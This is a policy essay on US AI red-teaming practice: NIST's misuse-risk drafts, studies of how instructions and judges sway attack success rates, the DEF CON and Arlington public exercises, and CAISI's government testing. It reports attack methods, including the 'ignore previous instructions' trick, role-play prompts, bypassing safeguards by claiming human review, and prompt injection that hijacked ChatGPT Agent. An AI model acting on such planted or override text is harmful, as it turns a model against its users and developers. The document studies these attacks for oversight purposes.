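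Both drafts cover the deliberate use of a model to endanger the public, for example to develop weapons, attack computers or produce sexual images of children. They leave out bias and invented facts, for which the institute refers readers to the Profile. The second draft also excludes accidental harm, so it would not cover a model that spread to other computers without anybody intending it, although the executive order required companies to report tests of that ability.

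Under NIST's drafts, a developer starts before training by writing "threat profiles", each describing an attacker, a malicious task and how a model could help with it. The developer then estimates the model's likely abilities from those of similar models, measures them as training proceeds, red-teams the safeguards and decides whether and how to release the model. Red-teaming the safeguards is Practice 4.2, one of twenty practices in the second draft.

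Under Practice 4.2, the red team stands in for a particular attacker. The developer gives the team a goal, picks people capable of reaching it, and compares their expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the team has only a week and the attacker would have a year, the developer can compensate by making the team's job easier, perhaps by giving it more access to the model or splitting a complex task into steps. The team should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. Developers should also find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, since an attack that needs the model's weights is less urgent than one that works in the public product, unless the developer plans to publish the weights.

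When a goal is too dangerous to pursue for real, the red team attempts a safer substitute. Under the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the developer must make sure that the substitute is at least as easy as the real task. If skilled testers fail at an easier task, attackers will probably fail at the real one, but failure at a harder substitute gives no such reassurance.

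The institute relaxed the red-teaming practice in its draft guidance between July 2024 and January 2025. Under the first draft, a developer who judged misuse of a model unlikely had to verify that an adequately resourced red team could not misuse it. The developer was also to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" and to define how long the results would hold, because attackers will read any jailbreak that becomes public in the meantime. Under the second draft, the developer had only to "evaluate whether" such a team could misuse the model. Independence became one factor in choosing testers, alongside expertise and diversity of perspective. The institute dropped the period of validity, though developers were still to consider what might become public. It also added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence.

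The second draft also calls for a set performance measure for the red team, where the first required only a goal. On elicitation, the institute had asked for systems "reasonably optimized" for the test, and now asked developers to maximise performance by adjusting prompts, adding software or training the model further. It added appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. The chemical and biological appendix describes three attackers outside governments: an organised violent group with some money, a lone scientist with a doctorate or similar experience, and a person or small group with malicious intent but little expertise. A developer can match a red team to each of them, which is more concrete guidance than the main text gives.

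The second draft also changed what a developer should record. Both drafts include the team's goal, composition, expertise, resources and time. The first also listed results at each level of access and a summary of the strategies the team had tried. The second omits the strategies and includes a "high-level summary" of the results. It adds the red team's own interpretation of the outcome, which is useful because the testers may disagree with the developer's conclusion.

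NIST recommends that developers regularly publish reports on the methods and results of their pre-release tests, in as much detail as public safety allows, and update them for each major version. It says developers should share fuller records with other companies "as appropriate" and may reserve sensitive details for national security authorities. The second draft describes the records as suitable for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing". A company could therefore follow the red-teaming practice, write everything down and publish only a summary.

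The second draft appeared five days before Trump revoked the executive order. The institute had cited the National AI Initiative Act as well as the order, so NIST kept a legal basis for finishing the work, and the comment period ran to its end. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the guidance as structured and pragmatic. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Its web page listing such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), showed the text as a second public draft when updated on 17 January 2025. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that the project had still been active in August 2025, but this is weak evidence that anyone is completing it.

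### From red teams to benchmarks

The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its next major guideline, NIST AI 800-2, dealt with a different kind of test, automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It released an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI drew on its experience of evaluating models with American developers, and expected to write voluntary guidelines on other types of evaluation later.

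Benchmarks are a sensible place to start because they are much easier to standardise than red-teaming, but guidance on benchmarks offers little help with that kind of open-ended search.

The United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and six other governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which earlier went by the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its July guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on AI 800-2, which it still links to as a draft. The network made the same choice to expressly exclude adversarial tests of safeguards, even automated ones. It also excludes experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task, and suggests that it may cover such tests in future.

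Some of its advice would nevertheless improve a red-team campaign. Evaluators who keep adjusting prompts to get the best out of a model should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If a program does the scoring, they should compare its scores with human scores on a representative sample. The network warns that too little effort to elicit a model's abilities can hide them, and that too much tuning to one set of questions can exaggerate them.

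NIST's other publications since 2025 also don't specify how much red-teaming is enough. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, which covers statistical models for benchmark results. AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026) reviews how organisations monitor AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature survey. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

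NIST has also used red-teaming in its own research. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for model testing, red-teaming and field testing. The scenarios included a meal planner and a system that was supposed to avoid spoiling television plots. NIST (2025) concluded from the pilot that the three kinds of test could together supply both expert judgements and the impressions of ordinary testers. The pilot showed that red-team findings can be used alongside other measurements, though its tasks were far removed from pathogens.

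The *CAISI Research Blog* has covered competitions to devise new attacks on models and ways that models cheat on tests. The centre now also has other priorities. NIST says its duties include helping to secure American dominance of international standards and working to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre can still write a red-teaming standard, but the government has not given it a new deadline for one.

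The table compares the guidance with the eight items. None of the guidance is binding, so "settles" means only that NIST recommends something definite. The last column covers only red-teaming.

| Item | AI 600-1 (final, 2024) | AI 800-1, first draft (July 2024) | AI 800-1, second draft (January 2025) | AI 800-2 (draft, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms to look for | Settles: twelve risks | Settles the field, deliberate misuse; developer picks the threats | Same as first draft | Omits |
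| Testers' skill | Leaves to developer | Leaves to developer, who compares testers with attackers | Same as first draft | Omits |
| Access | Omits | Leaves to developer | Leaves to developer | Omits |
| Elicitation effort | Omits | Leaves to developer: "reasonably optimized" | Settles the aim, maximum performance; developer sets the effort | Omits |
| Time | Omits | Leaves to developer | Leaves to developer | Omits |
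| Counting a success | Omits | Leaves to developer, who sets a goal | Leaves to developer, who sets a goal and a measure | Omits |
| Independence | Settles a minimum: not the model's own builders | Settles: outside experts | Leaves to developer | Omits |
| Content of the report | Leaves to developer | Settles: includes strategies and results by level of access | Settles: less on results, adds the testers' interpretation | Omits |

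### Why two campaigns are hard to compare

NIST leaves developers to decide, among other things, which threats to test and how to count a success. Recent experiments show that either choice can change a result enough to mislead someone comparing two reports.

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions given to red-teamers. They took five sets of real instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (to physical health, psychological health and autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the category, and the most detailed asked for instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker then used each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks on each of five open models, 22,500 attacks in all, and another model judged the answers.

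Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model under attack shifted them by about 1.31 (one standard deviation in each case). From a success rate of 17%, close to the experiment's average, these shifts would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Neither effect is large, but a reader who saw a gap of three or four points between two reports could not tell whether it came from the models or only from the instructions. Both factors are rough estimates, because the experiment covered only three kinds of harm and five models.

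More detailed instructions did not reliably produce more successes. When the instructions for GLM-5.2, the largest open model in the test, changed from physical harm to ricin, the success rate fell from 13.9% to 5.3%, apparently because the explicit request triggered refusals. Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that did not, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because both came with the original five texts, and other differences between those texts may explain part of the gap.

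The attackers in this study were programs, so it does not show that people respond to instructions in the same way. The main patterns did recur when the researchers used an unnamed commercial frontier model as the attacker and, separately, as the target. Most importantly for disclosure, Feffer and colleagues argue that a clean result cannot certify the absence of harms that the campaign's instructions never mentioned. They want reports to include the instructions, or at least describe them where the wording would help an attacker.

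The second experiment held the models' answers fixed and changed only the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The others mostly borrowed a definition or relied on whatever judging program they used. The researchers then sent 520 harmful requests to two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two attacks on each. One attack adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, and the other alters the model internally so that it stops refusing. Eight commonly used automated judges scored the same answers.

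For the first attack, the judges put the success rate between 1.9% and 7.7%. A human annotator put it at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to separate the models. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark made Llama 2 look weaker, at 4.4% against 1.9%, but it had missed most of the successful requests for misinformation, and the gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look weaker, at 7.7% against 3.5%, but it had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

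The measured success rate depends as much on the cut-off as on the judge. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3% from the same ratings. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers to the first attack, but 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered successful were among the other 112. The result therefore depends mostly on answers that are harder to score than obvious refusals.

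The judges agreed on large differences, and all of them put the success rate of the attack that alters the model at least 58 percentage points above that of the other attack. Their disagreement therefore matters most when success rates are low, as they now are for the best-defended commercial models. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator and small models, so their figures don't carry over directly to frontier systems. Their remedy takes little effort, though. They recommend that a report state what counts as harm, name the judge and its version, include its instructions and cut-off, and check it against some human ratings.

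Majumdar and colleagues have a more basic objection to the focus on the model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* they distinguish red-teaming a model from red-teaming the whole system around it. They would spread the system's red-teaming over seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. The team would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later it would examine the data, the software that connects the model to other programs, the monitoring after release and the disposal of records when the system is retired. Findings about the model should change the tests of the system, and vice versa. For example, if a model follows instructions hidden in documents, the team should re-examine every product that lets it read email.

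Their six recommendations include pairing red-teaming with ordinary testing, watching for changes in behaviour after release and standardising the reports of flaws. They concede that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to systems that behave differently from one attempt to the next. NIST's second misuse draft covers part of the proposal by asking developers to consider testing a model inside the product that uses it. The rest would be difficult to turn into a standard, because a regulator can count attempts against a model but cannot judge from a success rate whether a company thought hard enough about whether to build it.

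### Can flexible guidance support a legal duty?

One reason to leave so much open is the state of the science. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged in its drafts that methods for evaluating safeguards are immature, that weapons experts are scarce, and that realistically imitating a malicious actor can be dangerous or unethical. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance. It also objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike.

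Fixed tests also become less useful over time. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model on them, and the international network warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than they would on unseen material. A law that named today's attacks would reward companies for blocking those attacks while new ones spread. On this view, guidance should describe the aim, such as a red team as capable as the likely attacker, and let the developer decide how to reach it.

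The red-teaming recommendations in NIST's second misuse draft are reasonable advice for a company that wants to test well, but they give a regulator very little to use against one that doesn't. Three of the nine begin with the word "Consider", and a company can consider a step and reject it. If a developer hired two generalists for a week, kept a record of their work and concluded that they were "adequately resourced", an inspector who disagreed would have to prove what "adequately" means for an attacker the developer itself had described. The developer can also replace any practice with another if it explains why the alternative works at least as well, whereas a mattress maker can't replace the 30-minute flame test in this way.

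If a legal duty were built on this guidance, either courts would probably strike it down or interpret it narrowly, because companies could not know in advance what it required, or regulators would probably accept any documented process, and companies would only have to keep paperwork. Private evaluators and industry practice could gradually make the guidance's terms more precise, as has happened in other fields, but only if outsiders can see enough red-teaming campaigns to compare them.

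IAPS (2024) proposed a middle position before NIST had written anything. Its submission asked for guidelines that focus "on desired outcomes" rather than particular techniques, but it also asked NIST to set minimum resources for auditors and to guarantee outside assessors enough independence to choose their own methods. Techniques change every few months, but testers will still need pay, independence, time and access, so a standard could set requirements for these now and leave the choice of attack open.

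A company could meet a minimum requirement for testing inputs, such as hours, by hiring mediocre testers. The minimum would still exclude the worst testing campaigns, and an inspector could check it from contracts and access logs without judging the testers' ingenuity. It would need revision as models improved, and a minimum suited to the largest developers could be too expensive for a small one unless it varied with the model's capabilities.

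Rules about what developers report could go further than rules about how they test. NIST's lists of records, Feffer and colleagues' request for the instructions and Wan and colleagues' request for the judging rule are compatible, and none depends on agreement about how much red-teaming is enough. A law could require developers to state what they did on each of the eight items, with sensitive details going only to the government. A company that had done almost nothing could comply by saying so, but officials would at least know if a low attack success rate came from two people testing for one week, with a judge that counted only the most extreme answers.

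## Two public red-team exercises, in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024 the US government supported two events at which members of the public attacked commercial AI systems in person. The first, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, drew more than two thousand people, and its organisers published the results within eight months. At the second, in Arlington, Virginia, 30 testers tried out NIST's Generative AI Profile as a guide to red-teaming. Their report has apparently not been published.

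### How the companies came to DEF CON

The idea came from AI Village, a group that runs machine-learning events at DEF CON. Its *Generative Red Team Recap* describes how hard it was to get AI companies to agree. A few had shown interest before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People then began posting the chatbot's failures online, and the companies' lawyers and press officers expected the same from the hackers. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel.

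They revived the plan with Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, a group that promotes wider access to AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and led the design of the tasks. A trial with students in March went well, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy supported the plan, and the companies then joined. Mislove (2023) writes in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office also helped design the tasks. Eight companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

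In the negotiations, the organisers agreed to hide which company had made which model and to wait six months after the conference before disclosing the findings, much as people who find software flaws delay disclosure. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told the news site CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like" (*Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*).

### Twenty-one tasks and the people who graded them

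The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages over two and a half days. Participants had fifty minutes each and could choose among 21 tasks. In one, the participant had to extract a hidden credit card number from the model. In another, the model played a systems administrator at a fictional company, and the participant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. Other tasks were to get the model to make up a US law, give instructions for spying on someone, claim that one group of people is worth less than another, or get a sum wrong.

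When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading and earned points if the graders accepted it. The organisers had learned at a rehearsal at Howard University that one person could do the first sorting, but several people had to decide the final grades because no single grader had the cultural background to judge everything. Graders at DEF CON still disagreed, for example when a participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought the model was describing the profession's usefulness to society, but Chowdhury, who was also judging, counted the answer as a failure by the model, since "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

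### Two success rates from one event

The organisers released their results on 3 April 2024. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported that 2,702 conversations, or 15.5% of the total, had succeeded. Participants submitted only 6,384 conversations for grading, and graders accepted 42.3% of these. The slides give 45.39%, which does not follow from their own totals. The 15.5% and 42.3% rates are both correct, but the 15.5% rate includes every abandoned conversation as a failed attack, even those in which somebody was only getting used to the system.

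The rate also varied greatly by task. The table shows success rates from the published report, as quoted in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, and the number of conversations from the slides.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a geographic landmark | 1,069 | 61% |
| Misstate US law | 435 | 45% |
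| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Claim that one group is worth less than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

An overall figure therefore depends on which topics participants chose. If more of them had chosen human rights and fewer had chosen arithmetic, the same models would have looked safer. Calling the first row an attack is also odd, since a chatbot can miscalculate without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

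Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, then a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was very probably below about 0.5%. Successful attempts were harder to tell apart from ordinary use. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what a user already believes.

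The organisers listed role play among the successful strategies, but prompts beginning "You are a" succeeded in only 9.8% of 2,413 attempts, below the average for all conversations. Attempts may have been counted differently for the two success rates.

### What the published data leaves out

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces much of the final report. The report's five authors included staff from Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models. They described their analysis as independent and sent the text to all the partners for review before publication. The organisers also put the conversations online in a dataset they called "semi-public", which did not name the companies whose models produced the answers.

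The public learned who took part and how the chatbots did as a group, but the results could not help a hospital or school choose the safest one. Most of the participants CyberScoop interviewed had noticed large gaps between the models' defences, though, and at least one model had few or no safeguards.

The paper's argument against a league table was reasonable. Some companies had provided research models with little safety training, while others had provided a model with extra filters, so a ranking would have penalised the first group for the models they chose to enter. Labelling each model with its maker and its safeguards would have solved most of this problem. But it would probably also have kept some companies away, since the organisers had to work hard to get them to take part.

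### The Arlington exercise

In August 2024 Humane Intelligence and NIST announced a second competition, to test AI tools for office work. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) described an online round open to anyone in the United States, followed by an in-person round at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Companies could volunteer their products for testing.

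The online round was the red-teaming part of NIST's ARIA pilot, which included a meal planner and a television guide. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. The 30 highest scorers went to the conference in Arlington, which ran from 24 to 26 October.

According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 article in the magazine WIRED, the testers worked on four companies' systems: Meta's language model Llama, the AI-building platform Anote, the video-avatar generator Synthesia, and Robust Intelligence's product for protecting AI systems (the company is now part of Cisco). Over two days, they found 139 new ways to make these systems misbehave.

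Working in two teams, the testers tried to produce harmful outputs in each of six risk categories, evidently drawn from the twelve in NIST's Profile, and assessed how well each category worked as a guide for attackers. WIRED reported that some of the categories were too loosely defined to use. This is awkward for NIST because the list of harms is the most specific part of the Profile. If testers can't tell which category a leak of personal data belongs in, or whether a misleading answer counts as misinformation, two companies that both follow the Profile will report different totals for the same behaviour.

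Public accounts of the exercise don't identify the categories that failed. Kennedy and colleagues say only that the popular lists of harms are too broad for most engagements, because what counts as harm depends on where people use a system. NIST's own pilot supports this. When its annotators had to decide whether an application as simple as a meal planner had broken one of its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times, or 15% of the time (NIST).

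### Why the Arlington report stayed unpublished

In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one of the testers wrote that the group had documented its attacks in a report that "was never published". The tester added that this was January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the findings to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

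The political explanation is plausible but rests on unnamed sources and on timing. A former NIST employee also told WIRED that releasing such work had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change. If so, the change of president may have ended the chances of a report that was already stalled. By The Decoder's account, the new administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for this kind of red-teaming but also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework. It would have been awkward for NIST to publish a study of how well testers could apply its categories while it was under orders to rewrite them.

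NIST released the report on the ARIA pilot on 13 November 2025, about a year after the testing, with sample scores for applications it called A, B and C. Kennedy and colleagues presented a paper on the Arlington exercise at about the same time. They promise "scientifically significant results" but give none, and they refer to an "undisclosed" government partner, although NIST's part in the competition had been public for 14 months. The full report does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

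### Volunteers and experts

Experience with ordinary hacking was not much help at DEF CON. A security researcher with 20 years of experience in hacking competitions told CyberScoop that he "kind of struggled", while an 11-year-old got a chatbot to give detailed directions to a nonexistent volcano. Participants still varied widely in their skill at manipulating chatbots. Graders accepted 58 of the three winners' 72 submissions (81%), almost twice the overall acceptance rate.

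The Arlington organisers used this by letting anyone enter and then selecting people by score. One person who qualified wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that it was a real shift for developers to have to worry about "a humanities Ph.D. having the skills to break their model". Arlington's testers were also volunteers, but they had already shown that they could do the work.

The totals from the two exercises measure different things. DEF CON's 2,702, from 2,244 people, counts every success, so if a hundred people each got a model to get a sum wrong, the total would rise by a hundred. Arlington's 139, from 30 people, counts new methods, which makes it a better guide to what a developer still has to fix.

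The usual argument for a large crowd is variety. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) expect public testers to find failures that specialists would not think of, for instance across languages and cultures. Chowdhury helped organise both events, so is not a neutral judge. DEF CON offers some support, as a German-speaking doctoral student there found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English. But a varied crowd does not produce varied testing if people choose the same tasks. Only 414 conversations, about 2% of the total, went to the multilingual task, compared with 2,350 for the credit card number task.

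None of the 21 tasks concerned biological weapons or models that copy themselves, two of the four subjects on which Biden's executive order would soon require reports. A public crowd cannot test these subjects, because testing them requires specialists to judge the answers and a setting where dangerous answers can be kept secret.

Volunteers also have less say over the results than the companies do. For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They ask whether the public in such exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". At DEF CON, the companies got testing on a scale that an Anthropic official said they could not manage internally, and they were due to receive the data first. The volunteers never officially learned which company's model they had broken.

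### The cost of waiting

The DEF CON organisers had promised to disclose the results after six months but took nearly eight. The delay gave little protection, because most of what the hackers had found had no quick fix. The organisers wrote that attacks of this kind are hard to distinguish from acceptable use. The delay makes more sense as one of the concessions that got eight companies to take part. Models also changed in the meantime. On the day the results came out, ITPro Today reported research from Anthropic on a newer weakness, which came from models' growing capacity for long conversations.

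The organisers of the DEF CON exercise protected its results from being withheld by settling the terms of disclosure before the exercise began. The terms favoured the companies, but they included a date for disclosure, and the White House had publicly promised a full report. The government made no commitment on the public record to publish anything from the Arlington exercise.

In a later red-teaming competition run with Gray Swan, more than 400 people made about 250,000 attacks. The published results do not depend on the government alone, though NIST reports that its centre, CAISI, advised on the analysis and will receive data on the attackers' strategies.

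Most of the 139 Arlington attacks are probably out of date, since the companies have had two years to change their products. The testers' assessment of the risk categories would still be useful, because it concerns the Profile's definitions rather than any one version of a product.

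## US government testing since 2024, from public reports to classified results

In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a small team inside NIST, gained access to models that OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet released, whereas the testers in Las Vegas and Arlington attacked systems that companies had chosen to show to outsiders. The institute, which became CAISI in 2025, published some of its results for almost two years. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing, and the government has since kept secret nearly everything about its tests of American models, including the rules for running them.

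### The agreements of August 2024

The institute signed a memorandum of understanding with each company. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Biden's executive order had asked companies to report on their own red-teaming. Access to the models meant officials could also run tests that a company had not thought of or had preferred not to run. Because the memoranda depended on the companies' consent, they remained in effect after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

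Because the agreements were voluntary, they were also limited. NIST's announcement set no minimum period of access, no list of tests and no consequence for a model that did badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Outsiders had no right to see any results and learned only what the institutes and the companies chose to publish.

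### A joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US government initially published its test results. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes had tested the model and given Anthropic their findings before its release on 22 October. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared Claude with models already on the market, such as OpenAI's o1-preview.

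| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |

The American hacking test consisted of 40 public challenges, in which the model had to break into a computer system or do something similar. The two models' scores of 32.5% and 35% therefore mean that one solved 13 challenges and the other 14. Their order was reversed on the British test, which used different challenges. These results support only the rough conclusion that Claude was about as good at hacking as its best rival. In biology, Claude came close to human experts or beat them on some tasks and fell well short on others.

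The model's safeguards did worst; when the American team tried publicly available jailbreaks, the model usually gave answers it should have refused. The team tested only the safeguards built into the model, so a product with extra filters might have held up better. The institutes published their findings four weeks after the model went on sale and made no recommendation about release. They called the findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited, and more of either might have changed the conclusions.

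A month later the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. The American team used the same 40 hacking challenges, and o1 solved 18 (45%), including three cryptography puzzles that no other model in the comparison had solved. Because the test was the same, readers could see a change between October and December that system cards with different private benchmarks would not have shown.

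### The reports on DeepSeek

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025 and presented the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The best-known public work of the renamed centre, CAISI, was an evaluation published on 30 September 2025. It covered three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, alongside four American ones.

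CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American frontier models on 19 benchmarks. In some tests, it planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. When CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. The best American model also solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best model.

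These gaps are far too wide to be explained by the testers' choice of problems, but they are harder to interpret as a comparison of products. A company that runs its model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, while a downloaded model comes without that screening. Some of the gap between 94% and 8% may therefore reflect how the companies distribute their models. The government also had an interest in the outcome, since a poor result for DeepSeek served a policy of American leadership in AI. Outsiders were unusually well placed to check the results, because they could download the same models and run the tests that CAISI had taken from public sources.

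CAISI published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. It had no confidentiality agreement with DeepSeek and did not need the company's cooperation. Its work on American models depended on such agreements and on the developers' cooperation, and after 2024 the public heard about that work mostly from the developers.

### Flaws that companies repaired

Anthropic gave CAISI both released and unreleased models for red-teaming, along with documents on its safety mechanisms and the weaknesses it already knew about. *What we know about US stress tests*, a Reuters factbox by Rozen and Godoy, reports that the testers got past the safeguards by telling the model that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic said it had repaired both weaknesses.

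In 2025, CAISI found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates on a user's behalf. The attacker could keep control for the length of a session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI's September 2025 account, CAISI had found two ordinary software flaws that seemed useless at first because OpenAI's other defences prevented their use. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through planted text, and the combination succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

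Both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to describe their repairs as quick. They are still the clearest evidence that government red-teaming changed a product. The ChatGPT Agent case also closely followed the disclosure customs of software security, which worked because half of the problem was in ordinary software that programmers could fix.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies, although SecureWorld wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part.

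CAISI would test models before and after release, in classified facilities where necessary, and specialists from other agencies could take part. It disclosed that developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Officials can use those versions to see what someone who stole the model could make it do.

CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. If it began counting with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two a month. The total does not show how many different models CAISI tested, how long it spent on each, or how often a developer changed anything as a result. Published reports cover only a small share of these evaluations.

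SecureWorld reasonably questioned the companies' motives. By taking part, they help define what a safe model is, and they can cite the government's involvement when they sell to nervous customers. Diana Kelley, chief security officer of Noma Security, warned in the same article that such a review could become "a checkbox exercise". Outsiders need to see some of the results to tell a serious review from a formality.

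### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI's announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An earlier signing was cancelled because Trump did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order mostly concerns computer security, but Section 3, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models and gave the agencies 60 days to carry it out.

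Paragraph (a) required them to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Paragraph (b) required a voluntary framework, designed with the developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. A developer could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Finally, a developer could work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to strengthen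 their defences.

Under the framework's text, the 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin as early as 1 September, two months before the public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the framework.

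Under paragraph (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model regardless of the results.

It is less certain how voluntary this is in practice. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to consider the order alongside the administration's other actions, including requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that has seen the government act against a rival may not feel free to refuse an invitation. The full title of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

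### How it differs from the duty of 2023

The new order and the one Trump had rescinded are both meant to alert the government to dangerous AI abilities before they cause harm, but they differ in almost every other way.

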